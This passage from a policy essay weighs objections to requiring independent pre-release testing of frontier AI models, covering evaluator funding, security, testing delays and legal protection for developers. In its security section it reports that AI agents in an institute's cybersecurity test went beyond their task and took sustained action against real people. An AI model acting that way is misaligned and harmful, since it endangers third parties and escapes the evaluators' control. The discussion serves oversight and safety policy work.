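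The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, is more cautious. It accepts that outside assessments can add independence and expertise, but recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions alone. That is a reasonable objection to letting a company that wants to release its product decide whether outsiders assess it.

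The largest developers can afford to run existing benchmarks on a new model, which is cheap compared with training it. Who pays the evaluators is a more serious problem than the cost. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes charitable funding as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. A common fund would make evaluators less dependent on any one client for income. But the Forum represents the companies being tested, so somebody else should decide who receives the money.

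The security objection is stronger. Biological evaluators need versions of the model without safeguards, and every extra organisation with access is another place an intruder could get in. Evaluators can also lose control of a test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October.

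If a well-resourced government institute can have such an accident, a small private evaluator can too. A testing requirement should therefore set security standards for evaluators as well as developers. Developers need not hand over copies of the model, because evaluators can run most tests on the developer's servers. Testing with written questions carries much less risk than testing agents with internet access, so the strictest security rules can apply only to organisations that test such agents.

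The expected delay depends on the test. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days and ended before the release. A laboratory trial takes months, so a rule could require computer-based tests before each release and schedule trials separately, much as Righetti proposes. That would be reasonable at least for models that a company can still restrict after release.

The lack of an agreed process can also cause disruption. According to SecureBio, officials worried in June that users might get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide until the department lifted its restrictions. Two or three weeks of planned testing would disrupt a company less than a sudden withdrawal, though outside tests might not have settled the officials' concerns.

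These objections are good reasons to design a requirement carefully, but they do not outweigh the case for having one. The offer of legal protection is harder to defend. It depends on deciding whether a developer has dealt with the risks testers found, and GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. A developer might pass a weak test, make a small change and then be protected if the model contributed to a disaster. Until evaluators agree on what counts as adequate safeguards, the protection should be narrow, for example covering only the weaknesses a developer reported and fixed.

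The proposed requirement also has a gap, because it applies only to models that the government buys or deploys. A company could publish a model's weights without any independent test if no agency bought or deployed the model.
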